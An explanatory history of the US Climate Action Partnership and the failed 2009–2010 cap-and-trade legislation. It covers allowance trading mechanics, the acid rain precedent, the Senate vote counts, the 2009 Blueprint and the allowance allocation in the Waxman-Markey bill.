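# The US Climate Action Partnership and the failure of cap-and-trade in 2009–2010

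## Cap-and-trade, the Senate and the course of the bill

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) was a coalition of large corporations and environmental groups formed in January 2007 to press Congress for a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Its plan shaped the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, the Democratic representatives Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The Senate never voted on it or on any of the substitutes that senators drafted over the following year, and in July 2010 the Senate Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up trying to pass one.

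In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) reports two explanations for the bill's failure that she often heard from Washington environmentalists: that the recession made such a law impossible, and that President Obama could have won it had he put it ahead of health care. Skocpol herself attributes the failure to the Republican Party's move to the right, the conservative Tea Party protests of 2009, and a campaign that relied on bargains among insiders with too few organized citizens behind them. In *The Too Polite Revolution*, a history that the Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned, the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013) also blame tactical errors by the environmental groups, which did not foresee the backlash against the House vote and started their Senate campaign too late. Other critics hold that the corporate partners never fully supported the bill, that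 fossil fuel companies outspent its backers, or that it conceded too much to polluters to deserve to pass.

### How a cap works

Cap-and-trade is a legal limit on total emissions, divided into permits that companies can buy and sell. Each permit, called an allowance, covers one ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in another greenhouse gas. At the end of each year, a company gives the government one allowance for every ton it emitted and pays a penalty if it has too few. The number of allowances shrinks over time.

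Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tons a year, and the law caps their combined emissions at 140. Plant A can cut up to 60 tons by switching fuels, at $20 a ton. Plant B can cut only by installing equipment, at $60 a ton. A conventional regulation might require each plant to cut 30 tons, for a combined cost of $2,400. Under cap-and-trade, the government could give each plant 70 allowances and let the owners trade them. B's owner saves money by buying allowances for less than $60 each, and A's owner profits by selling them for more than $20. If they agree on $40, A cuts 60 tons, keeps 40 allowances to cover its remaining emissions, and sells the other 30 to B. Emissions total 140 tons under either policy, but with trading the cuts themselves cost $1,200, half the cost under the regulation.

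| Rule | Tons A cuts | Tons B cuts | Net cost to A | Net cost to B | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant must cut 30 tons | 30 | 30 | $600 | $1,800 | 140 |
| 70 free allowances each, trading at $40 | 60 | 0 | $0 | $1,200 | 140 |
| All 140 allowances auctioned at $40 | 60 | 0 | $2,800 | $4,000 | 140 |

The government can also sell the allowances, as in the bottom row. The plants make the same cuts, because using up an allowance costs its owner $40 whether the owner bought it or got it free. But the two owners now pay the government $5,600 on top of the $1,200 that the cuts cost. The choice between an auction and free allocation (giving allowances away) therefore shifts a great deal of money but doesn't affect emissions, and legislators can fight over it at length without changing the cap.

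Free allowances do not necessarily protect customers. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) points out that a company in a competitive market will still charge customers for the allowances it uses, because it could have sold them, and its shareholders collect a windfall. State commissions that set electricity rates according to a utility's costs are unlikely to let it charge for allowances it received free, so bills stay lower. The same national rule would therefore affect households differently from state to state.

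Covered companies may also use offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made outside the cap, in place of allowances. If Plant B's owner pays farmers $10 a ton to capture methane from manure ponds and collects 30 credits, B no longer needs A's spare allowances. Plant A then has to cut only 30 tons, and the two plants together emit 170 tons under a cap of 140. The atmosphere is no worse off as long as the farmers' 30 tons of cuts are real and they would not have captured the methane anyway. Someone has to check both conditions, and the second is hard to verify.

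### The acid rain precedent

By 2007 cap-and-trade had a good record. In the 1980s, sulfur dioxide from coal-burning power plants was causing acid rain in the northeastern United States and Canada. Most environmentalists wanted the government to make utilities install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust. Utilities and high-sulfur coal producers, concentrated in the Midwest, fought this with the help of the region's legislators in both parties. *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (McCauley, Barron and Coleman, 2008) counts more than 70 acid rain bills before 1989, none of which passed.

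The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), later a leading member of USCAP, helped break the deadlock. Two of its board members were married to senators, the Republican John Heinz of Pennsylvania and the Democrat Tim Wirth of Colorado, and in 1988 the two senators launched Project 88, a set of proposals for using market incentives against pollution. After George H. W. Bush won that year's presidential election, EDF's president, Fred Krupp, telephoned the new White House counsel, C. Boyden Gray, and suggested emissions trading as the way to fix acid rain. Gray put EDF's staff to work drafting the legislation, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade*. When the White House produced wording that limited only the rate of emissions at the dirtiest plants, EDF refused to support it without a hard cap. Bush accepted the cap and chose a cut of ten million tons instead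 of the eight million his advisers recommended. Other environmental groups were furious, and some members of their joint coalition tried to censure EDF for dealing with a Republican White House. Krupp was still EDF's president twenty years later, when USCAP campaigned for cap-and-trade.

The 1990 sulfur dioxide program gave Republicans a market in place of detailed orders from regulators, and it gave environmentalists a fixed ceiling on emissions, lower than the cost of older methods would have allowed. Midwestern utilities got free allowances, which Chan and colleagues judge were critical to winning the support, or at least the acquiescence, of the power companies that stood to lose most. They also describe members of Congress fighting hard for a larger share for the utilities back home. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which contained the program, by 89 to 11, and the House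 passed them by 401 to 21. In both chambers 87 percent of Republicans voted yes, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012). In 2009, 4 percent of House Republicans voted for Waxman-Markey.

The program did what its designers promised. Power plants cut their sulfur dioxide emissions from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36 percent, while generating 25 percent more electricity from coal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had forecast a cost of $6.1 billion. In 1998 an industry research institute put it at $1.7 billion and the think tank Resources for the Future at $1.1 billion. Utility executives had feared costs of $5 billion to $25 billion a year. This gave advocates of a carbon cap an obvious reply to alarming cost estimates, since industry's earlier predictions had been wrong.

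Not all of the saving came from trading, though. Schmalensee and Stavins trace a large part of it to the deregulation of railroads in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which made it cheap to haul low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to plants in the East. About a third of the early emission cuts came from that change rather than the program. A later study led by the economist H. Ron Chan, *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits*, compares the actual costs in 2002 with those of a uniform emission standard that would have achieved the same total emissions. The published version puts the saving that year at $200 million, a substantial sum but far less than the difference between $6.1 billion and $1.1 billion. The working-paper version (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) also finds that trading moved emissions from western plants to eastern ones with more people downwind, causing $2.4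 billion more damage to health than if every plant had emitted only what its own allowances covered.

The precedent was also narrow. It covered some 3,200 generating units in a single industry, where a cleaner fuel was already arriving by rail. A carbon cap would reach much of the economy. The 2008 Senate bill, according to Voteview's *110th Congress > Senate > Vote 587*, applied to large coal users, the natural gas sector, and companies that make or import petroleum fuels.

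### Sixty votes

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but senators can first delay it indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending a filibuster requires 60 of the 100 senators to vote for "cloture", so an absence is in effect a no vote. The main way around the filibuster is reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget-related bills pass by simple majority. Its rules exclude provisions whose effect on spending or revenue is merely incidental, which makes it awkward to use for a large regulatory program, although allowance auctions do raise revenue.

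Democrats and their allies never held more than 60 Senate seats in 2009 and 2010, and supporters of cap-and-trade could not win all of those votes. A price on carbon raises the cost of coal power most, because coal emits the most carbon dioxide for each unit of electricity. A Democrat from a state that mined coal, pumped oil or ran its factories on coal power would be voting to raise costs at home. Skocpol concludes that supporters needed Republican votes to replace those of these Democrats.

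The pattern was already visible in October 2003, when the Senate first voted on climate legislation. Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican, proposed returning emissions to their 2000 level by 2010. Their plan lost 43–55, but they had said beforehand that they would consider more than 40 votes a success, according to AIP's *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003). AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003) lists six Republicans in favor and ten Democrats against. Seven of those Democrats came from Louisiana, North Dakota, Arkansas and West Virginia, and the other three from Montana, Michigan and Georgia.

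McCain and Lieberman tried again in June 2005 and lost by a wider margin, 38–60. They had added more than $600 million in subsidies for new nuclear plants, which looked like a way to attract Republicans. The number of Republicans in favor stayed at six, and four Democrats who had voted yes in 2003 switched to no, as Salon's *While world burns, Democrats say no to nukes* (2005) reported. Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, Barbara Boxer of California and Tom Harkin of Iowa gave the nuclear provisions as their reason.

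By 2008 Boxer chaired the Senate's environment committee and was leading the next attempt. Lieberman, by then an independent, and the Republican John Warner of Virginia had written a bill that would cut emissions to 17 to 19 percent below 2005 levels by 2020, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming*. President George W. Bush threatened a veto. The Senate agreed by 74 votes to 14 to take up the bill, then spent much of the week quarreling over procedure. Snow (2008), in *Lieberman-Warner cloture vote falls short; bill pulled*, describes Republicans demanding that the clerk read the whole text aloud. On 6 June a motion to end debate received 48 votes to 36, twelve short of the 60 it needed. The yes votes came from 39 Democrats, seven Republicans and two independents, and only four Democrats voted no.

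Supporters were encouraged because six absent senators, including the presumptive presidential nominees, Obama and McCain, had written that they backed ending debate. John Kerry of Massachusetts added them to the 48 and told The Washington Times (2008) that the total of 54 could grow to nearly 60 once the sponsors worked out some Democrats' differences.

Kerry's count of 54 was generous. On the same day, ten Democrats wrote to Boxer that they could not support final passage of the bill as it stood. They were Debbie Stabenow and Carl Levin of Michigan, Blanche Lincoln and Mark Pryor of Arkansas, Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, Jim Webb of Virginia, Evan Bayh of Indiana, Claire McCaskill of Missouri, Ben Nelson of Nebraska and Sherrod Brown of Ohio. All but Brown had just voted to end debate. Without those nine, Kerry's count falls to 45, fewer than a simple majority. The 45 included McCain,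 who said he would not support a bill without provisions to expand nuclear power. Such provisions had driven away Democrats in 2005.

Grist reported at the time that the ten had asked for stronger limits on cost, more money for new technology, more allowances for industrial states, protection for manufacturers against foreign competitors, wider use of farm and forest offsets, and a federal program that would override state programs. Brown, one of the more liberal members of the Senate, said of the bill's effect on Ohio, "We might as well throw a going-away party for the steel industry."

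Hill Heat's hostile commentary *Ten Democratic Senators Voice Industry-Based Concerns With Climate Legislation* (2008) compared the letter with the published demands of coal and manufacturing lobbies and found the two nearly identical. It also listed the bill's existing concessions: 18 percent of the initial allowances free to fossil-fueled generators, 11 percent free to energy-intensive manufacturers for ten years, and permission for companies to meet up to 30 percent of their obligation with offsets. The resemblance does not settle whether the senators were serving lobbyists or constituents, since these industries employed many of their voters. Either way, anyone drafting a bill for 2009 could tell from the letter which Democrats' votes were missing and roughly what those senators wanted.

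### Chronology, January 2007 to July 2010

- **January 2007:** USCAP launches and calls for mandatory limits on emissions.
- **2 April 2007:** The Supreme Court rules that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, which opens the way for EPA to regulate them without a new law.
- **18 October 2007:** Lieberman and Warner introduce their cap-and-trade bill.
- **6 June 2008:** The Senate falls twelve votes short of ending debate on it.
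- **4 November 2008:** Obama wins the presidency, and Democrats enlarge their majorities in both chambers.
- **15 January 2009:** USCAP publishes the Blueprint, its detailed legislative proposal.
- **February 2009:** Congress passes the Recovery Act, an economic stimulus, and Obama's first budget message lists climate and energy legislation among his top priorities, alongside health care and education.
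- **26 June 2009:** The House passes Waxman-Markey, 219–212.
- **August 2009:** Protesters confront Democratic members of Congress at town hall meetings over health care and the climate bill.
- **October 2009:** Kerry, Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham of South Carolina begin to write a Senate bill meant to win Republican support.
- **December 2009:** Governments meet in Copenhagen for climate talks, and the United States arrives without a law.
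- **19 January 2010:** The Republican Scott Brown wins a special election in Massachusetts, which leaves Democrats and their allies with 59 Senate seats.
- **23 March 2010:** Obama signs the health care law.
- **24 April 2010:** Graham withdraws from the three senators' effort.
- **12 May 2010:** Kerry and Lieberman release their bill without him.
- **22 July 2010:** Reid abandons the attempt to pass a cap in the Senate.

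## The case for bargaining with industry

By 2006 the Senate had voted down a carbon cap twice, and the leaders of several large environmental groups doubted they could win one alone. They settled on an insider strategy of negotiating with officials and companies. If the companies that would pay for a cap first agreed on its terms with the groups that wanted one, Congress would have much less to fight about. Frances Beinecke, president of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), recalls in Bartosiewicz and Miley's history that environmentalists knew they "could not lift this across the finish line" without partners.

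### Building the coalition

USCAP grew out of conversations in 2004 among Fred Krupp of EDF, Jonathan Lash of the environmental research group World Resources Institute, and Jeffrey Immelt, the chief executive of General Electric. GE was about to launch a line of cleaner products that Lash had advised on, and Krupp urged Immelt to support a mandatory cap with trading. Immelt had commercial reasons to listen, since GE was the country's largest maker of wind turbines and he expected tougher emissions rules anyway. By 2006 he had told Krupp and Lash that he was ready for a coalition that would call for legislation.

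Whittingham (2008), in *The US Climate Action Partnership*, uses interviews with five insiders to reconstruct what followed. Chief executives talked privately at first, with no facilitator and no minutes, and the early group did not meet face to face for three or four months. One company and four environmental groups formed the core. They recruited a second company, then drew up a list of others, some of which declined. From July 2006 staff met at the offices of the Meridian Institute, a mediation firm in Washington, and discussed each point until everyone agreed. They dismissed a carbon tax at the outset, because Republicans opposed any new tax and because a tax does not guarantee a particular level of emissions. The staff planned to stop at general principles, but the chief executives also wanted policy recommendations and numerical targets. One interviewee said the members' lobbyists were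 always more cautious than their bosses.

This was one reason the coalition required chief executives to take part. They served as its board, and the head of any company that wanted to join had to write to all of them accepting the founding document. Members could publicly argue for stricter or looser policy within that document's limits. As one interviewee put it, "we're all green but here's my shade." Bartosiewicz and Miley put annual dues at up to $100,000. Using a budget of $2.35 million, Whittingham estimates that dues in 2007 were about $78,000 for a company and half that for an environmental group.

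USCAP launched on 22 January 2007 with ten companies: Alcoa, BP America, Caterpillar, Duke Energy, DuPont, FPL Group, General Electric, Lehman Brothers, PG&E and PNM Resources. Its four founding environmental groups were EDF, NRDC, the World Resources Institute and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change. Their statement, *A Call for Action*, urged Congress to cut emissions by 10 to 30 percent within fifteen years and by 60 to 80 percent by 2050, as the National Wildlife Federation (2007) reported when it joined that May. Krupp called the agreement "a game changer" in Environmental Defense Fund's *Leading Companies Call For Bold Action on Global Warming*. Lash said corporate leaders were "actually asking to be regulated" in The Washington Diplomat's *U.S. Finally Warming Up To Global Climate Change* (2007).

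By January 2009 the coalition had 26 companies and five environmental groups. The Nature Conservancy had joined, as had ConocoPhillips, Shell, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, Dow, Deere, Exelon and the mining company Rio Tinto, among others. USCAP had chosen companies from as many industries as it could, and most of them stood to lose something under a cap, which was supposed to make their support more persuasive. It never invited the leading wind and solar companies. Southern Company and American Electric Power, the country's two largest emitters of carbon dioxide, rejected the plan.

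### The argument

The founders' reasoning had four steps:

1. Large companies would join because they expected regulation and wanted to shape it.
2. Their support would win over Republicans, and Democrats from coal states, whom environmentalists could not reach.
3. A text that business and environmentalists had already negotiated would survive Congress.
4. A modest cap, once in force, could be tightened later.

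There is good evidence for the first step. "You're either at the table or on the menu," DuPont's lobbyist Michael Parr told Bartosiewicz and Miley. The companies preferred one federal law to a patchwork of state programs, and after the Supreme Court's April 2007 ruling they also faced the prospect of EPA rules. Some of them thought the environmental groups were in the stronger position. "With the NGO memberships with us, victory is inevitable," a corporate interviewee told Whittingham, referring to the millions of members of groups like EDF. Skocpol later argued that the campaign never organized enough of those members to make a difference.

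The founders could cite John Warner, the Virginia Republican who co-wrote the 2008 Senate bill, as support for the second step. Another of Whittingham's interviewees recalled Warner saying that he had to think differently about the issue once chief executives and environmentalists made the request together. This account is secondhand and comes from one person with a stake in the strategy, though Warner did co-write the bill.

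Duke Energy, which ran twenty coal-burning power plants in the United States, was the most important company here. Its chief executive, Jim Rogers, had worked with Krupp on the acid rain law while running another utility. The two men are the central figures of *The Climate War* (2010), for which the journalist Eric Pooley spent three years following the campaign. Pooley admired Rogers for accepting a cap but did not see him as a simple convert. In *Eric Pooley, "The Climate War"* (Sherman, 2010), an online discussion of the book, he describes Rogers as "playing every side," first for the cap, then against it, then for it again.

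The third step in the argument was that if members so diverse could agree, Congress could too. Lash made this claim when USCAP released its detailed plan, saying in NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009) that "USCAP has redefined what is possible." This was the weakest step, because the members had all volunteered to negotiate and each received something for signing. Senators from Ohio or West Virginia had not taken part in the negotiations, and the companies most opposed to a cap had stayed out.

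Pooley defended the fourth step in the discussion with Sherman's readers. "I think the most important thing is to get started," he wrote, even with weak targets, provided that the program was soundly structured. He argued that Congress could lower the cap once the law had shown that clean energy would not wreck the economy. The acid rain program gave his argument some support, since it had cost far less than industry predicted. Pooley was not neutral, and he later became a senior vice president at EDF. But as Skocpol points out, he interviewed USCAP's leaders during the campaign and finished his book before the campaign failed, so the book records what they believed at the time.

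### What the Blueprint proposed

USCAP took two years to turn the 2007 statement into a detailed proposal, and the effort nearly broke up the coalition. In July 2007, two senators proposed a cap with a maximum price on allowances. Rogers and other utility executives praised the bill, but USCAP's environmental members opposed it because companies could exceed the cap by paying that price. Only six of USCAP's corporations and three of its environmental groups supported the Lieberman-Warner bill in 2008. "Whether CAP comes out whole or not is in doubt," one insider told Whittingham that winter.

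On 15 January 2009, five days before Obama's inauguration, USCAP's members published *A Blueprint for Legislative Action*, 24 pages of joint recommendations. Under the proposal, the environmental groups would get a mandatory cap on emissions from most of the economy, with steep cuts written into law through 2050. In return, the companies would get ample offsets, free allowances at the start, and public money for cleaner coal.

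| Subject | What USCAP proposed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2020 | 14 to 20 percent below 2005 | The exact figure; each member could lobby for its own within the range |
| Emissions in 2030 and 2050 | 42 percent and 80 percent below 2005 | Possible revisions after periodic reviews |
| Offsets | Up to 2 billion tons a year at first, 3 billion at most | How many more a reserve could release, and at what price |
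| Free allowances | A "significant portion" at first, including perhaps 40 percent for local electricity and gas distributors | Most other shares, and the date when free allocation would end |
| Auctions | A minimum price of about $10 a ton, rising over time | The share of allowances to auction |
| New coal plants | Limits on emissions for plants permitted from 2015, stricter from 2020 | Whether Congress would pay for the equipment |

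The environmental groups conceded the most on the 2020 target. They entered the talks wanting emissions 25 to 40 percent below the 1990 level by that year, but the Blueprint's range would do little more than return emissions to the 1990 level.

Offsets were the main way to hold down costs. A new Carbon Market Board would set an annual limit on their use, and projects inside the United States could supply half or more of the total allowed. The government would also keep a reserve of additional offsets, such as credits for protecting tropical forests, and sell them whenever allowances rose above a trigger price. Those sales would not count toward the annual limit. If the reserve ran short, the board could, as a last resort, sell allowances borrowed from future years.

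The free allowances came with more conditions. Local distributors would have to pass the value of their allowances on to customers, through lower rates or help with saving energy. To prevent windfalls, power generators that sold into competitive markets would get only enough to cover costs they could not pass on. Manufacturers would get help only while they faced foreign competitors without similar limits. The free allowances would shrink as low-carbon technology became practical, though USCAP conceded that Congress might have to lengthen the transition.

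The coal provisions depended on carbon capture and storage, which traps a plant's carbon dioxide and buries it. Plants permitted from 2015 could emit no more than 1,100 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, about half the normal rate, and plants permitted from 2020 no more than 800. A plant permitted between 2009 and 2015 could open without the equipment, but once enough capture projects were running elsewhere, its owner would have four years to install it. The government would pay for each ton buried, an estimated $90 for the first projects. Some members supported the limits only if Congress enacted these payments. If it did not, or if regulators did not write the storage rules in time, the limits would be delayed.

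Eileen Claussen of the Pew Center told reporters at the launch that "all components of the plan are linked." James Handley, who attended for the Carbon Tax Center, which wanted a tax instead of a cap, heard the panel say that members would agree on some parts of a bill and disagree on others. Krupp said they had taken no position on whether a new law should limit EPA's authority or override state programs. So the companies had endorsed the Blueprint as a package without promising to support any bill that resembled it, and each could object if Congress removed the part it valued.

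### The first objections

Joe Romm, a climate blogger at the liberal Center for American Progress, responded in a ThinkProgress post, *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan*. He thought the plan was inadequate as a final law and worse as an opening position, calling it "unilateral disarmament" before conservatives and fossil fuel companies had begun to weaken the bill.

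Romm's best argument was that offsets might let companies meet the 2020 target without reducing their own emissions at all. The target required cutting US greenhouse gas emissions, which were about 7.2 billion tons in 2005, by 1.0 to 1.4 billion tons, and companies could use 2 billion tons of offsets a year. USCAP answered that EPA would have to certify every offset as a real, permanent cut that would not have happened otherwise, and that with fewer offsets the same spending would pay for a weaker target. Much then depended on how well EPA screened the offsets. Romm cited a Stanford analysis of the offset market under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which found that between a third and two-thirds of the credits did not represent actual cuts. If a third of the 2 billion tons were worthless, emissions would exceed the cap by about 670 million tons, roughly half to two-thirds of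 the reduction that USCAP promised for 2020.

He was just as scornful of letting companies build coal plants now and add capture equipment later, which he likened to "the check is in the mail." The partners replied that allowance prices would be too low before 2025 to pay for capture, so without subsidies and a standard, companies would keep building ordinary coal plants. Rogers noted at the launch that China was building them ever faster. "We must find a way to remove CO2 emissions from coal," he said.

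Free allowances drew the most criticism, partly because Obama had promised during his campaign to auction all allowances. Friends of the Earth, which was not in the coalition, called them a giveaway to polluters worth hundreds of billions of dollars. When Handley asked the panel why it had not followed Obama, Peter Darbee of PG&E said the allowances would go to local distributors, which would pass the benefit to consumers. That answers the charge of a windfall, at least for this share of the allowances. Handley replied, also correctly, that households with lower bills have less reason to save energy. Protecting consumers from the price weakens one of the ways a cap works, and other emitters have to make larger cuts.

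The National Wildlife Federation left USCAP before the Blueprint came out. Jeremy Symons, its senior vice president, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that it was the wrong time to commit to a compromise and that the plan "needed to be stronger." The group still supported cap-and-trade, and in *NWF Backs Rep. Waxman's Push for Quick Climate Action* (2009) it promised its full efforts for a strong bill on Waxman's timetable. It disagreed with the remaining partners about when to concede. The partners replied in USCAP's *Summary Overview* that policymakers had asked them for a detailed consensus. After the 2007 launch, lawmakers had asked for help in drafting bills, and the coalition had nothing ready to give them.

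Waxman, who now chaired the House energy committee, had similar doubts about the timing. According to Pooley, whose account Bartosiewicz and Miley summarize, when Krupp came to discuss the Blueprint, Waxman told him to push for deeper cuts. Krupp answered that the companies could be flexible about the cuts if they got free allowances to keep costs down. Waxman was "a little surprised to be hearing this industry argument from an enviro," and he wondered why EDF and NRDC had aligned themselves with industry so early instead of demanding more and leaving room to bargain. John Passacantando, a former head of Greenpeace USA, said more bluntly that nothing is easier to sell to Congress than something weaker.

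Krupp was proposing to trade money for lower emissions, which is a good trade for an environmental group. But it was a poor opening offer if the companies, or the legislators who spoke for them, would have accepted the deeper cuts for less. Nobody outside the companies could know in January 2009 whether they would. Scientific American's *Why the Right to Emit Carbon Dioxide Is Given Away* called free allowances the "glue" that held the committee's Democrats together behind the bill later that year. Romm had dismissed the Blueprint as a dead end, but Breakthrough Institute's *Blast from the Past* observes that it became the framework for Waxman-Markey, with the features he disliked still in place. Romm later decided that the bill was better than he had expected, though still not good enough.

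Conservatives objected for other reasons. Waxman gave USCAP the committee's first hearing of the new Congress, on the morning of the launch. Republicans called the coalition self-serving, and Joe Barton of Texas read out its members' falling share prices. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, accused the companies of using government to increase their profits. Immelt and the others answered that a cap would stimulate investment and create jobs. The strategy did rely on companies like GE hoping to gain. The hearing also worried the partners. Nikki Roy of the Pew Center said that by appearing under Waxman's sponsorship, "we lost a lot of our credibility as a bipartisan initiative."

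### Why it looked sound in January 2009

The Blueprint's long-term target matched Obama's, and the partners still had reason to think they could find Republican votes. John McCain had co-sponsored three climate bills, the latest in 2007, and had just run for president promising a cap on emissions. Skocpol writes that environmentalists took his support for granted and asked only when they could arrange for him to play a decisive part in a Senate deal. Newt Gingrich, the former Republican speaker of the House, had appeared with the Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a 2008 advertisement urging action on climate change. Republicans had also voted for cap-and-trade before, in the acid rain law.

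Some insiders were less confident. In the winter of 2007–08, one told Whittingham that USCAP did not have 60 Senate votes for the bill then pending and would not get them. Another warned that a coming recession would make any bill harder to pass. A third said the fight had little to do with party and called it "an issue of regional economics." The letter from the ten Democrats in June 2008 supported this view, and the Blueprint offered states like theirs free allowances, offsets and money for coal. But only seven Republicans had voted to end debate on the day of the letter. USCAP could offer a great deal to senators worried about what a cap would cost their states, but much less to those who opposed any cap.

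## What the Waxman-Markey bill did

Waxman and Markey published a draft bill on 31 March 2009. It kept to the framework of the Blueprint but did not say who would receive the allowances, the question with the most money at stake. *Summary of Waxman-Markey Draft Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (Holt, 2009) explains that industry groups wanted the allowances to be free at the start, while others wanted auctions that would raise money for consumers. Over the next twelve weeks, the two sponsors bargained with other House Democrats to decide who would receive the allowances, and they loosened several other parts of the draft.

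### The cap and the other measures

The bill that passed the House would have cut emissions from covered companies to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020, 42 percent below by 2030 and 83 percent below by 2050. Power plants and the companies that refine or import petroleum fuels would have come under the cap in 2012, factories emitting more than 25,000 tons a year in 2014, and local natural gas distributors in 2016. The cap would then have covered 84.5 percent of US emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009). Farms and homes would not have needed allowances, though they would have paid more for fuel and power. A company with too few allowances would have paid a penalty of twice the latest auction price for each ton it was short, and would still have owed the missing allowances the following year.

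Much of the bill had nothing to do with trading. Among its other measures:

- Large electricity suppliers would have had to meet 20 percent of demand in 2020 with renewable power and energy savings. Savings could supply a quarter of that, or two-fifths if a state's governor asked. The March draft had demanded 25 percent by 2025.
- New coal plants would have had to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by half if they received permits before 2020, and by 65 percent if they received them later. The earlier plants had some years to comply.
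- The government would have spent 5 percent of the allowances on protecting tropical forests, aiming to prevent 720 million tons of emissions in 2020.
- Importers of goods such as steel from countries without adequate climate policies might have had to buy special allowances. The Congressional Research Service doubted that officials could run this scheme, and warned that it might break world trade rules.
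- EPA would have lost several of its powers to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and states could not have enforced their own caps from 2012 through 2017.

USCAP had taken no position on the last of these. The companies gained a good deal from it, since the prospect of EPA rules was one of their reasons for negotiating.

The World Resources Institute, a USCAP member, estimated that all the measures together could cut net emissions in 2020 to 28 to 33 percent below 2005 levels. Much of the difference between that range and the 17 percent cap depended on the forest program, and therefore on what happened in other countries.

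### Who received the allowances

News reports usually described the initial split as 85 percent free and 15 percent auctioned. The table shows the shares in 2016, the first year the cap would have applied to every covered industry, and in 2030. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service, with some smaller categories combined.

| Recipient or purpose | 2016 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Local electricity distributors, for their customers | 30.5% | 0 |
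| Merchant coal plants and generators with long-term contracts | 5% | 0 |
| Local natural gas distributors, for their customers | 9% | 0 |
| States, for users of heating oil and propane | 1.5% | 0 |
| Low-income households, from auction revenue | 15% | 15% |
| Rebates to all households, from auction revenue | 0 | 30% |
| Energy-intensive manufacturers facing foreign competition | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Oil refiners | 2.25% | 0 |
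| Carbon capture, clean vehicles and energy research | 6.25% | 6.5% |
| State energy efficiency and renewable programs | 7.1% | 5% |
| Tropical forests | 5% | 3% |
| Adaptation, worker assistance and other purposes | 5% | 17% |
| Sold in earlier years | 0 | 17% |
| **Total auctioned** | **16.5%** | **65.3%** |

The utilities' free allowances would have shrunk to nothing between 2026 and 2030. By 2035 the government would have been selling about 70 percent of all allowances and returning much of the money to households in equal payments. Obama had promised to auction all the allowances from the first day, but the bill would not have reached something like that policy until the 2030s.

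### Free allowances and the incentive to cut

In the earlier example of two power plants, free allowances didn't change the cuts, and the same is true when a company gets only some of the allowances it needs. If a plant emits 1 million tons a year and its owner receives 800,000 free allowances, the owner has to buy 200,000 more, which cost $5.6 million at a market price of $28 each. Cutting 100,000 tons at $20 a ton would cost the owner $2 million but save $2.8 million on allowances, a gain of $800,000. Without any free allowances, the owner's total bill would be far higher, but the same cut would still cost $2 million and save $2.8 million.

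A company that emits *e* tons and receives *A* free allowances pays *p* × (*e* − *A*) when allowances cost *p* each. If *A* is larger than *e*, this amount is negative, and the company makes money by selling its spare allowances. Emitting one ton less is worth *p* to the company, whatever the size of *A*.

This holds only if the company cannot change *A* by its own behavior. The bill broke that condition for merchant coal plants, which sell power into competitive markets, by tying their free allowances to how much electricity they generated. Suppose such a plant emits one ton per megawatt-hour and earns half an allowance for each megawatt-hour. Generating one more then uses up an allowance worth $28 but brings in $14 worth of new ones, which halves the cost of continuing to run. A memo written for Greenpeace, Point Carbon's *Waxman-Markey (ACES 2009)* (2009), concluded that the free allocation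 would keep old merchant plants operating longer. (Greenpeace opposed the bill, as did the climate scientist James Hansen.)

The bill also gave allowances to manufacturers facing foreign competition according to their output. Each factory would receive allowances equal to its industry's average emissions per unit, multiplied by the number of units it made. A steel mill that found a cleaner process would keep its full rebate and need fewer allowances, so it would still have a reason to change its methods. It would have much less reason to make less steel. In this case Congress intended that effect, because it did not want production to move to China.

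The largest free allocation went to local electricity and gas distributors, which had to use the allowances for the benefit of their customers. If a distributor used them to keep the price per kilowatt-hour down, customers would see no increase and would have no new reason to save power. The bill therefore told distributors to pay the relief, as far as practicable, as a fixed rebate. For example, a household that uses 12 megawatt-hours of coal power a year causes about 12 tons of emissions. At $28 a ton, it would pay 2.8 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or $336 a year. It would get the same rebate however much power it used, so cutting its use by a tenth would still save it about $34 of that increase.

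Whether this would have worked depended on how closely people read their electricity bills. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Senate can strengthen climate legislation by reducing corporate welfare* argued that most households would look only at the total, and cited modeling by Resources for the Future that assumed the same. In that model, using 30 percent of the allowance value for relief through utilities, instead of auctioning those allowances and dividing the proceeds equally, raised the average household's cost of meeting the cap by 51 percent, because other sectors had to make more expensive cuts. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen said the bill never defined a "benefit" to ratepayers and left fifty state commissions to interpret it.

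### How much industry kept

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had studied the acid rain program, thought the press had misread these free allocations as a corporate giveaway. In *The wonderful politics of cap and trade*, published in Grist, he calculated that under the version that had just passed committee, 17.1 percent of the allowances' value from 2012 to 2050 would go to private industry and 82.9 percent to consumers and public purposes. Earlier studies had estimated that 13 to 21 percent would compensate the industries they considered for their losses, so in his view companies as a group would receive roughly what the law would cost them.

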